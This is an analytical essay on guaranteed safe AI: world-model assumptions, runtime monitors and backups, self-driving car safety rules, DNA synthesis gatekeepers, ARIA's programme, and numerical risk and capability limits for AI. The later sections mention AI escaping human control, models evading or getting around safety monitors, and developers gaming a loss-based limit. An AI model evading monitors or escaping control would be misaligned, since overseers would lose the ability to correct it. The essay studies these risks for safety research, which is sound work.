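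The guarantee relies on a list of theories that includes the true one, much as a risk assessment relies on a complete list of accident sequences. Bengio and colleagues hope that future methods could work with partial theories, like people's cautious accounts of what might go wrong, so that the list would not need to include a complete and correct model. They also leave open how to estimate the weights efficiently and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in those estimates.

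More experience might not correct a wrong model. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that an AI agent with a misspecified model of the world can settle into stable, harmful behaviour. In a simple case, an agent wrongly believes that a safe method does not work, so it never tries the method and never finds out that it does. Some safety guarantees assume that agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. According to *Epistemic Traps*, a misspecified model invalidates those guarantees. The paper proposes limiting what an agent can believe so that unsafe behaviour never seems rational to it. This problem is in the agent's world model, not the verifier's, but the remedy again requires designers to choose the right starting beliefs.

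### "Every method relies on assumptions"

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because developers must then convince others that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

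Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this objection applies to every approach, because any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that may be false. A world model only makes those beliefs explicit. Testing, for example, also relies on such beliefs: a self-driving car may complete a million test miles safely, but the result could stop applying if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

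The reply shows that proofs are not uniquely fragile, but not that they deserve more confidence than the alternatives. A test on a real road includes influences that nobody thought to list, but covers only the situations that occur during the test, whereas a proof covers every situation in the model, including those an attacker would look for, but no influence outside it. This is a good reason to use both, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of methods. The danger is that developers with a proof may feel less need for tests.

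The authors also argue that accurate enough models must be possible if AI is as dangerous as they fear. An AI system that could take control from humans would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough. But such a system might make its predictions in a form that no human could audit. It would also only have to predict the results of its own plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the specification forbids. And an AI system can do great damage by accident, without predicting anything well.

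### "Regulators can challenge explicit assumptions"

Dalrymple and colleagues write that developers in other dangerous industries must state the assumptions behind their risk figures, and that regulators and the public can dispute those assumptions. The researchers want the same for AI.

TEPCO's tsunami assumptions were explicit too, and the geologist who warned a government panel in June 2009 knew what to object to. But nobody had a deadline for acting on the objection, so TEPCO could keep using the old estimate while experts studied a new one.

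Under the framework, a guarantee can expire after a fixed period, and the system must then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless its developer verifies it again. Delay would then no longer favour the operator. A regulator could refuse to renew the guarantee until the developer had answered a serious objection. This would also raise the stakes of each renewal, and at Hamaoka the rigged earthquake estimates followed pressure to restart the reactors. The regulator would need access to the work behind the model as well as the finished version.

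Regulators also have to understand the world model they are reviewing. Wang and colleagues note that a simulator built from physical equations may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas the validity of a learned simulator depends on its training data and how well it generalises. A Level 1 model has hardly any explicit assumptions to challenge. At higher levels, AI may write models much faster than people can read them.

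Ammann expects that as machines take over the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans will have to audit carefully. The programme is funding tools to show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also has to solve the more basic problem of giving outsiders good reason to believe that a proof describes the system actually in use.

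Regulators may not get the power to demand any of this. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper, which checks its outputs before they take effect. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the programme has shifted towards making society more resilient.

### "Monitors and backups can act when the model fails"

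The most practical reply is to prepare for the model to be wrong. A runtime monitor compares the system's observations with the model's predictions and disables the AI system if they disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off can itself be dangerous, for example when the AI is controlling a moving car, so a simpler backup system must bring things to a safe state. The backup should rely on weaker assumptions than the main system, so that it still works when the main system's assumptions fail.

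In the formula of Ord and colleagues, a monitor and backup reduce the chance of failure given that the assumptions fail, which a better proof cannot do. But they have to work fast enough:

time to detect + time to switch + time to reach safety < time until harm

On the day of the Fukushima accident, the Japan Meteorological Agency correctly forecast a tsunami of 10 metres or more, but only about six minutes before the main flood, too late to move a generator or seal a basement. An AI system can act much faster than a tsunami. If its first harmful act is irreversible, such as publishing a dangerous secret, the monitor may have nothing to detect until the harm is done.

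A monitor is slow to detect a world model's errors about rare events. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step, but the true probability is 1 in 100. The monitor would need about 330 steps on average before the evidence favoured the higher figure by 100 to one, and by then the event would have happened about three times. That is acceptable for a brief sensor fault but not for a fatal accident.

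A monitor can do better if the same error also affects ordinary predictions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a method for systems with a learned world model and a safety filter, which blocks actions that the model predicts will lead to failure. If the model is wrong, the filter can be overconfident where the danger is greatest. The method uses incoming observations to estimate the model's current prediction error, then corrects the filter's safety score to allow for it. This lets the system become more cautious without shutting down. The method works only if the model makes visible errors before the dangerous moment. The filter also learns what counts as failure from examples that people have already labelled safe or unsafe.

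The backup and the main system must also not be vulnerable to a common-cause failure, like the one that disabled the generators at Fukushima Daiichi. In an AI system, the shared weakness could be a sensor, a data set or the world model itself. Wang and colleagues warn that systems that combine prediction with planning or evaluation can fail in this way because their parts share data and internal representations. A model's evaluation of an AI system is good evidence only if the model is sufficiently independent of that system.

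In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) find the same weakness in a common design for self-driving cars. One part builds a model of the road, another chooses an action, and a guard checks that the action is safe. Engineers can build the guard to a very high standard, but if it relies on the same model of the road, it will approve driving into a pedestrian whom the model has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest either assuring the model or giving the guard its own simpler model, as in an emergency brake with its own radar. A simple guard may brake when it does not need to, and it protects against only a few dangers, so they also suggest adding an intermediate safety system that uses a different model from the main system's.

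ARIA's programme includes designs in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller receive a safety certificate as a single system. Certifying them together would catch conflicts between the parts, such as a monitor that hands over control too late for the backup to recover. But the certificate holds only relative to a formal model, and if that model leaves out an event that disables both controllers, the proof will not cover it.

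Using different models for the monitor and the backup reduces this risk, but by an amount that is hard to calculate. If the monitor misses one failure in 100 and the backup fails one time in 100, together they let through about one failure in 50, because either fault defeats the protection. A second pair would reduce that to about one in 2,500 if it failed independently of the first. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they write that it is difficult to demonstrate the benefit in a particular case and to estimate its size.

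## Attempts to apply the framework to cars, DNA synthesis and infrastructure

A good enough world model is harder to write for some applications than for others. Supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI have argued about self-driving cars and DNA synthesis machines, and the British agency ARIA has paid teams to try the approach on infrastructure. The table shows what each guarantee would consist of. Infrastructure has two rows because ARIA began with systems such as power grids and later turned to cybersecurity.

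| Application | World model | Safety specification | Theorem to prove | Assumption comparable to the design wave height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Cars moving in lanes, with limits on how hard each accelerates and brakes | The car never causes a collision | The car's driving rules always leave it room to stop | The hardest braking by the car in front |
| DNA synthesis machine | The machine, its software and the ways someone might tamper with it | The machine makes only approved sequences | No other request gets through | Everything on the approved list is safe |
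| Power grid controller | The network, with a range for demand | Currents and voltages stay within limits | The controller keeps them there for any demand in the range | The highest demand |
| Firewall | The code and the processor that runs it | Only permitted traffic passes | No series of messages makes the code pass anything else | The ways an attacker can reach the system |

### Self-driving cars

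Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that self-driving cars should be a thousand times safer, and that test drives can't show that they are. The tests would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the driving software would mean starting again. Simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because a simulator that gives the right accident rate for one driving program may not do so for another. The new program might do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not reproduce their confusion.

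Three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules that interpret the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. The guarantee is that a car following the rules will not cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from steering into it, and the only way to rule that out is not to drive. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

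The simplest rule sets the gap that a car must keep from the one in front:

d = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)²/2b − v<sub>f</sub>²/2B

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub>, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. During that time the rear car may still be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms add up to the furthest the rear car can travel before it stops, and the last is the front car's shortest stopping distance.

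The proof is by induction. Two cars can't collide without first getting closer than d. Once they do, the rear car has the response time to react, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that one of these happens before the cars touch. The next dangerous moment therefore also begins from a safe gap, and the argument repeats for as long as the car drives. In traffic, the car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each neighbour and obeys the strictest. This works only because the rules never require a car to speed up for someone approaching from behind, which could conflict with having to brake for the car in front.

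B, the hardest braking assumed for the front car, is a design limit like the wave height assumed at Fukushima Daiichi. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second and the rear car takes half a second to respond. During that time it accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared (a), then brakes at 5 or more (b). If B is 8, the required gap is 55 metres. If the front car actually brakes at 10, the rear car needs 66 metres, and with only 55 it hits the stationary car at about 38 kilometres per hour in the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in this situation.

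A crash would not be certain, because the formula assumes that the rear car accelerates while it responds and then brakes no harder than it must. If it braked at 8 m/s² instead of 5, it would stop about 25 metres short of the car in front. A similar margin, which nobody had added to cover an underestimated hazard, protected the safety equipment at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

The designers could choose a larger B, but cars would then need longer gaps and the lane would carry fewer of them. With no limit on B, a car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still, and the gap in the example grows to 111 metres. With cars 5 metres long, the lane carries about 930 an hour instead of 1,800. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, since they determine what drivers may assume about one another. That would also keep the choice away from manufacturers, who have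 a commercial interest in cars that don't hold up traffic.

The proof also assumes that the car's hardware and software work without error and that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception separately, through redundant sensing systems, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support a target of one death in a billion hours. That much data is enough only if the systems fail independently. If each of two systems fails in one hour out of 32,000, independent failures coincide in about one hour in a billion. But if half of each system's failures come from fog that blinds both, they fail together in one hour out of 64,000.

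*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-assisted proof of the rules for movement along a lane. Its method also turns the model into code that can run in a driving simulation, where monitors measure how well the model and the simulation agree. A disagreement can expose an error in the model before any car is on the road, provided the simulation includes whatever the model left out.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring whether a car in use is still within its intended operating conditions. Such a monitor could detect snow, or a road that is not on the map, and make the car slow down or stop. It is less useful for B, because a car cannot measure how hard the car in front can brake until that car brakes.

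### "Provable safety modulo assumptions"

An online essay presented RSS as an example of provable safety in the physical world, and originally claimed that if all cars followed the rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. One critic called this obviously false, because the road might be more slippery than the software estimates, the software might misread the road layout from accurate sensor data, or an obstruction might force cars off the marked lanes. The critic also objected that RSS expects pedestrians to follow rules, which they often do not.

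The essay's author corrected the claim to say that such cars would not *cause* accidents, and noted that RSS does require care around pedestrians. On a residential street, for example, a car must be able to respond and brake while staying at least 50 centimetres from anyone on foot. In the author's view, a car could prevent every accident only if it controlled everyone else on the road.

The correction makes the claim defensible, but the claim now guarantees only that the car will not be to blame for a crash. A pedestrian who steps out without looking is hurt just as badly whether or not the car was at fault. Many human drivers slow down near a school even when the law does not require it, so a fleet of cars that are never at fault could in principle injure more children than human drivers do. RSS has a rule for places with limited visibility, but that rule also depends on an assumption about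 how fast a hidden person might appear.

Another participant, a machine-learning researcher, argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because proof would require an exact measure of a car's uncertainty about things it has never encountered, such as a new kind of scooter. They suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from", and proposed measuring progress by how far the field reduces its assumptions. The essay's author put the phrase in the title. One supporter of the idea worried the name was not catchy enough and preferred "guarantee", since a shop can guarantee a product without claiming to have proved anything.

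The longer name is more accurate, and the proposed measure works well for RSS. Assuming that no car brakes harder than 10 metres per second squared is weaker than assuming a limit of 8, and in the example it requires 11 more metres of road. The measure does not work for assumptions that nobody has written down.

The essay also suggested letting an unverified AI system drive while simple, verified code blocks any action that breaks the rules. One commenter expected that this code would either block so much that the car drove badly or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The worry seems exaggerated for following distances, where the code only has to check speeds and gaps. It is more serious for the RSS rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The author agreed that this rule is the hardest to verify but said that the guarantee about fault does not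 generally need it.

### DNA synthesis

DNA synthesis machines make DNA to order, and one fear about advanced AI is that it could help someone order something dangerous. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested a broader guarantee that the risk of harmful use would stay below a cautious limit for any sequence.

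Andrew Dickson replied that nobody can model harm of this kind well enough. Predicting exactly what an unfamiliar sequence would do to people would require simulating human bodies over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The specification would also have to cover every way that harm can come about. A cruder model could estimate the risk, but Dickson considers an estimate that a machine makes something dangerous 1 per cent of the time much less useful than a guarantee that it never does.

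Dickson adds that no engineered product in physical use comes with a proof of this strength. A proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a great deal of money, so if such proofs were practical, people would already be selling them. This is a reasonable ground for scepticism, though a weaker one now that AI has made proofs much easier to produce. AI's help with proofs still does not provide the missing biological knowledge.

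Omohundro answered that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and a gatekeeper between the AI system and the synthesis machine would refuse everything else. He said the proposal had never been for a computer to judge which sequences are harmful. Checking a request against a list needs no simulation of the body, and a proof can cover every possible request. Another defender found Dickson's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims somewhat reasonable, but complained that Dickson had misrepresented a narrower proposal, which this defender attributed to Dalrymple and colleagues.

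Dickson and Omohundro can both be right, because they are discussing different guarantees. The narrower one relies on the board that writes the list to judge what is harmful, and the board can't simulate the human body any better than anyone else. If the list consists of forbidden sequences, the guarantee doesn't cover dangers that nobody has listed, much as a PRA omits unlisted accident sequences. A list of approved sequences is safer, because the machine then rejects anything not on it. But researchers often need new DNA, so the board would face constant pressure to approve requests quickly. The proof would not show that the board had judged them correctly, or stop a customer from misusing an approved sequence.

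The guarantee also does not cover machines without a gatekeeper. Suppose a list of forbidden sequences covers 95 per cent of the dangerous requests people would make today. A gatekeeper with a flawless proof that it enforces the list would block all of those, but people who intend harm could then try the other 5 per cent or look for an unprotected machine. The risk may therefore fall by much less than 95 per cent. Tsunamis are easier to plan for in this respect because they do not adapt to defences.

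Someone might also tamper with the machine itself. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the secret keys the device needs. Omohundro accepts that a proof against physical attack requires a model of the device and of what the attacker can do, and that this goes beyond common practice today. An attack with better tools than the model covers would be a beyond-design-basis event.

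A critic who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argued that supporters in such disputes cite closed, well-understood problems to show that guarantees are feasible, but general-purpose AI to show that they are necessary. The critic called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied in early 2025 that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA was funding projects that should serve as tests.

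### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has given £59 million to the programme, which began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. In the original structure, as ARIA describes it, some teams would develop the mathematical tools, one non-profit organisation would receive £18 million for the machine learning, and other teams would apply the results to areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

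Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project, SAGEflex, aims to coordinate many small devices on the electricity grid that can shift their demand. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI agents learn by trial and error, could do this at scale. But grid operators won't adopt it without safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*. The team set out to build test problems and a software platform, then connect the platform to ARIA's planned gatekeeper.

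In a hypothetical guarantee for a power grid, a cable can carry 3 megawatts. The world model assumes that homes on the cable never use more than 2 megawatts, so the controller may give 1 megawatt to electric car chargers, and a proof shows that the cable never overloads. On an exceptionally cold evening, the homes use 2.2 megawatts. The proof no longer applies, and the cable carries 7 per cent more than its limit until someone or something reduces the charging.

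ARIA changed direction before its application teams had finished. In November 2025, with general-purpose AI improving quickly, it cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity its main application.

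The programme had set out to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA, faster progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk systems openly available. The existing cyber-physical projects could continue to their planned end. ARIA changed its priorities without reporting that guarantees for physical systems had failed, but the change means the programme will produce less evidence about those guarantees than originally planned.

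The bet on general-purpose AI has gone well so far. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

Software also suits the method because its boundaries are clearer. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals covers "pure cyber" attacks, which are made by sending bits through wires to code that runs on hardware. These attacks work by finding an input that makes the code do something its designers did not intend, so a proof that rules out all such behaviour would prevent them. The definition excludes attacks that rely on deceiving staff, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers, or leaks through physical effects such as a chip's power use. Pure cyber accounts for an estimated 30 to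 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all of it would still leave most of the cost.

One target Dalrymple favoured was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send messages over the internet instead of dedicated wires. A proof could establish that the firewall passes only permitted traffic, but not that every permitted command is safe for the grid or that no intruder has stolen an authorised operator's password.

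The call for proposals warns that a specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, and trusted components may rest on assumptions that fail in use. ARIA therefore planned to hire an independent "red team" to attack everything the other teams build. Each cycle lasts eight weeks, with six for building and proving, one for the attack and one for drawing lessons from it. The red team can follow the work throughout, so it can do more in its week than outsiders could, but real attackers will have much longer.

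By late 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The first were due to start on 1 September, so a project that began on time would have completed one cycle by the end of October. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further deadline for proposals on 31 October. Among the older projects, the SAGEflex team has published a method for coordinating devices that accounts for uncertainty and the network's limits, according to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

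Neither Ammann's 2026 account of the programme's aims nor ARIA's programme page describes a demonstration that measured what happens when the world model is wrong. A funded team may have run one that neither source mentions. The red-team exercises come closest, since a successful attack on correctly verified code must have used something the proof didn't cover.

Engineers could run a similar test for a power grid by putting a controller with a safety proof in a simulator where demand exceeds the range the proof assumes. They would record how long the monitor takes to detect the excess, how far the cables overload and whether the backup works. Repeating this at steadily higher demand would locate the system's cliff edges, as Japanese operators had to do for their nuclear plants after 2011. The test would still miss anything the simulator's designers had not thought of.

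### Closed systems and visible failures

A firewall has the most closed environment of these systems. Everything that reaches it over the network is a string of bits, so a model can cover every possible input. Engineers can also attack a copy as often as they like before anyone relies on the firewall. Once it is in use, though, a broken assumption may be hard to notice, because a competent intruder tries to leave no trace.

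Roads are far more open, but a false assumption about braking is easy to detect. When a car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, B, the car behind can measure it, usually without crashing, because the gap was larger than the minimum or the rear car braked harder than it had to. A fleet that drives a million hours a day would meet a once-in-10-million-hours event about every ten days. Its operator could correct B within weeks, whereas great tsunamis on the coast around Sendai may be a thousand years apart. These data can't help the first car whose gap is too short, and they accumulate much more slowly for rare combinations, such as a hidden pedestrian on an icy road.

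The power grid is partly closed. Engineers know the physics of cables well, but demand depends on weather and people. Meters would show the overload in the example almost at once, and since the cable can tolerate a small overload for a while, the controller could cut the charging before the cable overheated. This correction would fail if the meter were faulty, or if the controller relied on the same meter as the monitor.

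The gatekeeper on a DNA synthesis machine also has a closed task, since it only compares requests with a list of approved sequences. But if the board has approved a dangerous sequence by mistake, a monitor on the machine would detect nothing wrong, because the sequence is on the list and the machine is working as proved. The first evidence of the error would come from outside the machine, possibly months later, after people had been harmed.

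## Nuclear-style risk limits for AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk an AI system may pose. Nuclear regulators already express such decisions as numerical limits. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on how AI developers could show that their risks are acceptable, cites two American limits. The risk that a reactor accident kills someone must stay below 0.1 per cent of certain other risks that Americans face, and a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Some AI researchers and campaigners want similar requirements for AI developers, though they do not always name a number.

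### What the campaigners ask for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark co-founded, released the latest proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026. The proposed US federal law would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys dangerous AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The institute's summary gives no numerical limit, so the law's strictness would depend on what the testers had to find.

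The Future of Life Institute (2025) had already called for legally binding safety standards like those in other high-impact industries. In an explainer on that proposal, it argued that AI companies should have to provide satisfactory evidence of safety before release, as carmakers and drug companies do. It also argued that products with more potential for harm should face higher standards, so that nuclear reactors, for example, are not tested in the same category as sandwiches. The demand goes back at least to its *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which called for licences that put the burden of proof on developers and for audits before large training runs.

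NDTV reported that Stuart Russell, who like Tegmark is a co-author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. In a 2025 newspaper interview (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*), Russell argued that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

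That conclusion implies a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The interview also cites estimates from the heads of AI companies, including 10 per cent from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25 per cent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but those are for catastrophic harm in general and specify no time period. Pichai's 10 per cent would match Russell's 1 in 1,000 a year if the risk were spread evenly over a century. If it were spread over a decade instead, the risk would be about 1 in 100 a year, and the systems would be ten times further over the limit.

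Russell's figure for reactors is also a thousand times stricter than the American limit on core damage. If the world's roughly 440 reactors all just met the American limit, one would suffer core damage about every 23 years, compared with about every 23,000 years under Russell's figure. Anyone who wants AI to be "as safe as nuclear power" therefore has to say which figure they mean.

Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, an archived newspaper article, describes a paper in which he and three of his students call this probability the "Compton constant". The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first test of an atomic bomb after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in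 three million. According to PC Gamer, Tegmark's own estimate for highly advanced AI is 90 per cent, about 2.7 million times Compton's figure. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and calculated the number, the results would create political pressure for common safety rules.

Despite its name, the Compton constant would vary with the design of the AI system and the safeguards around it. Compton could base his calculations on a physical theory of fusion, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system might escape control.

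The campaigners have a practical reason for wanting binding rules. Fortune (2026) reported that Russell believes the head of every major AI company would like to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive. A limit that applied to every company would reduce this pressure.

### How a developer would calculate the number

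*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for assessing the risks of AI systems. Assessors start from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its access to other systems. They trace how each aspect could lead to harm in society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then assign each harm a likelihood band and a severity band, and record the evidence and assumptions behind their choices. A software tool combines the results into a report card.

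Starting from the system's abilities should help assessors identify accidents that have never happened. The bands suit a field with little data, but they are too coarse to show that a system meets a limit of 1 in 100 million.

The arithmetic for a single sequence is the same as for a reactor. In an invented example, 1,000 people a year ask a model to help them attack a water supply. The model's safeguards fail on one request in 100, the developer's monitoring misses one in ten of those failures, and one in 100 of the remaining attackers causes serious damage:

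1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/100

The developer should expect one serious attack per century. Testers can measure how often the safeguards fail, and the developer can check its monitoring by planting false requests. But somebody has to guess how many people will attempt an attack and how many will succeed.

For extinction, the calculation would rest almost entirely on such guesses. Confirming from experience, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly risk is below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million years without an extinction. A theoretical argument is also unlikely to be reliable enough. Suppose an assessment puts the risk at the limit, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its assumptions are false, and the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 100 if they are. By the formula of Ord and colleagues, the possibility of false assumptions adds a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000,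 which is a thousand times the limit.

Reactor regulators partly avoid this problem by also limiting core damage, which is more common than mass casualties and comes before them. An AI regulator could similarly limit how often models get around their monitors or gain unauthorized access. Developers could measure those rates, although using them to estimate the probability of catastrophe would still require modeling what happens next.

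### OpenAI's capability limits and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting something easier to measure than risk. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large collection of writing. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gives probability p<sub>i</sub> to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over N tokens is

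L = −(1/N) × Σ log p<sub>i</sub>

and its perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower losses.

In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to current monitoring, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning.

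On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made this company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they proposed allowing the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

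A capability limit is more like a cap on a reactor's power than a limit on its core damage frequency. It gives no probability of an accident, and it makes people safer only if danger rises with the quantity it limits. But it does not require a complete list of hazards. Pachocki would have developers stop because they could no longer see what their models were doing, regardless of which hazards the models posed. The American FLEX rules similarly start from a plant without power rather than from a particular flood.

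Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from feedback to solve problems and write code. The table gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, which Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability.

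| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but the losses in the comparison come from OpenAI.

Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A model reaches the limit when its loss falls far enough, so a developer can avoid it by making the loss look worse. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, explains that changes to the training method could do this at almost no cost and without making the model weaker. A developer under such a limit would face much the same temptation as Chubu Electric at Hamaoka, because it would itself calculate the number that determined whether it could continue.

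Two honest developers could also get different figures for equally good models. Suppose two models predict the same passage with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 120 tokens and the other into 150. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so a limit that stops models with losses below 0.9 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing losses per token would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this if both developers used the same text.

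Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. If he is right, the limit could make some models more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on perplexity might slow progress. Open-weight models with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). On this estimate, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result holds for the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit led them to put all their effort into other methods. Caputo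 (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws aimed at the scale of pretraining would miss gains from letting models reason for longer when they answer.

Faisal reports that Kaplan would track loss along with three other measures: a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. A developer would find it harder to distort several measures at once, although a single change in training could still affect all of them.

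### Fukushima Daiichi would have passed

By TEPCO's calculations, two of the three reactors that melted down in 2011 met Russell's limit, and the third narrowly missed it. The calculated risk for each reactor was less than 1/700 of the American limit.

The main objection to a numerical risk limit for AI is that it applies only to the hazards analysts have counted. TEPCO's figures left out tsunamis, and a stricter limit would not have added them. A strict limit may encourage such omissions, because leaving out an awkward hazard lowers the total and costs much less than building a safer plant. An AI developer could carefully estimate the chance that customers misuse a model but leave out the chance that the model misbehaves inside the company. The regulator would then receive a low, correctly calculated number that did not cover the larger danger.

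Defenders of numerical limits can reply that no sensible nuclear regulator relies on the number alone. Designers also provide several layers of protection, outside experts review the analysis, and operators have to revise their hazard estimates. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, look at the whole risk-management framework in industries such as nuclear energy and aviation, as well as the thresholds. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI has asked for "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before each release.

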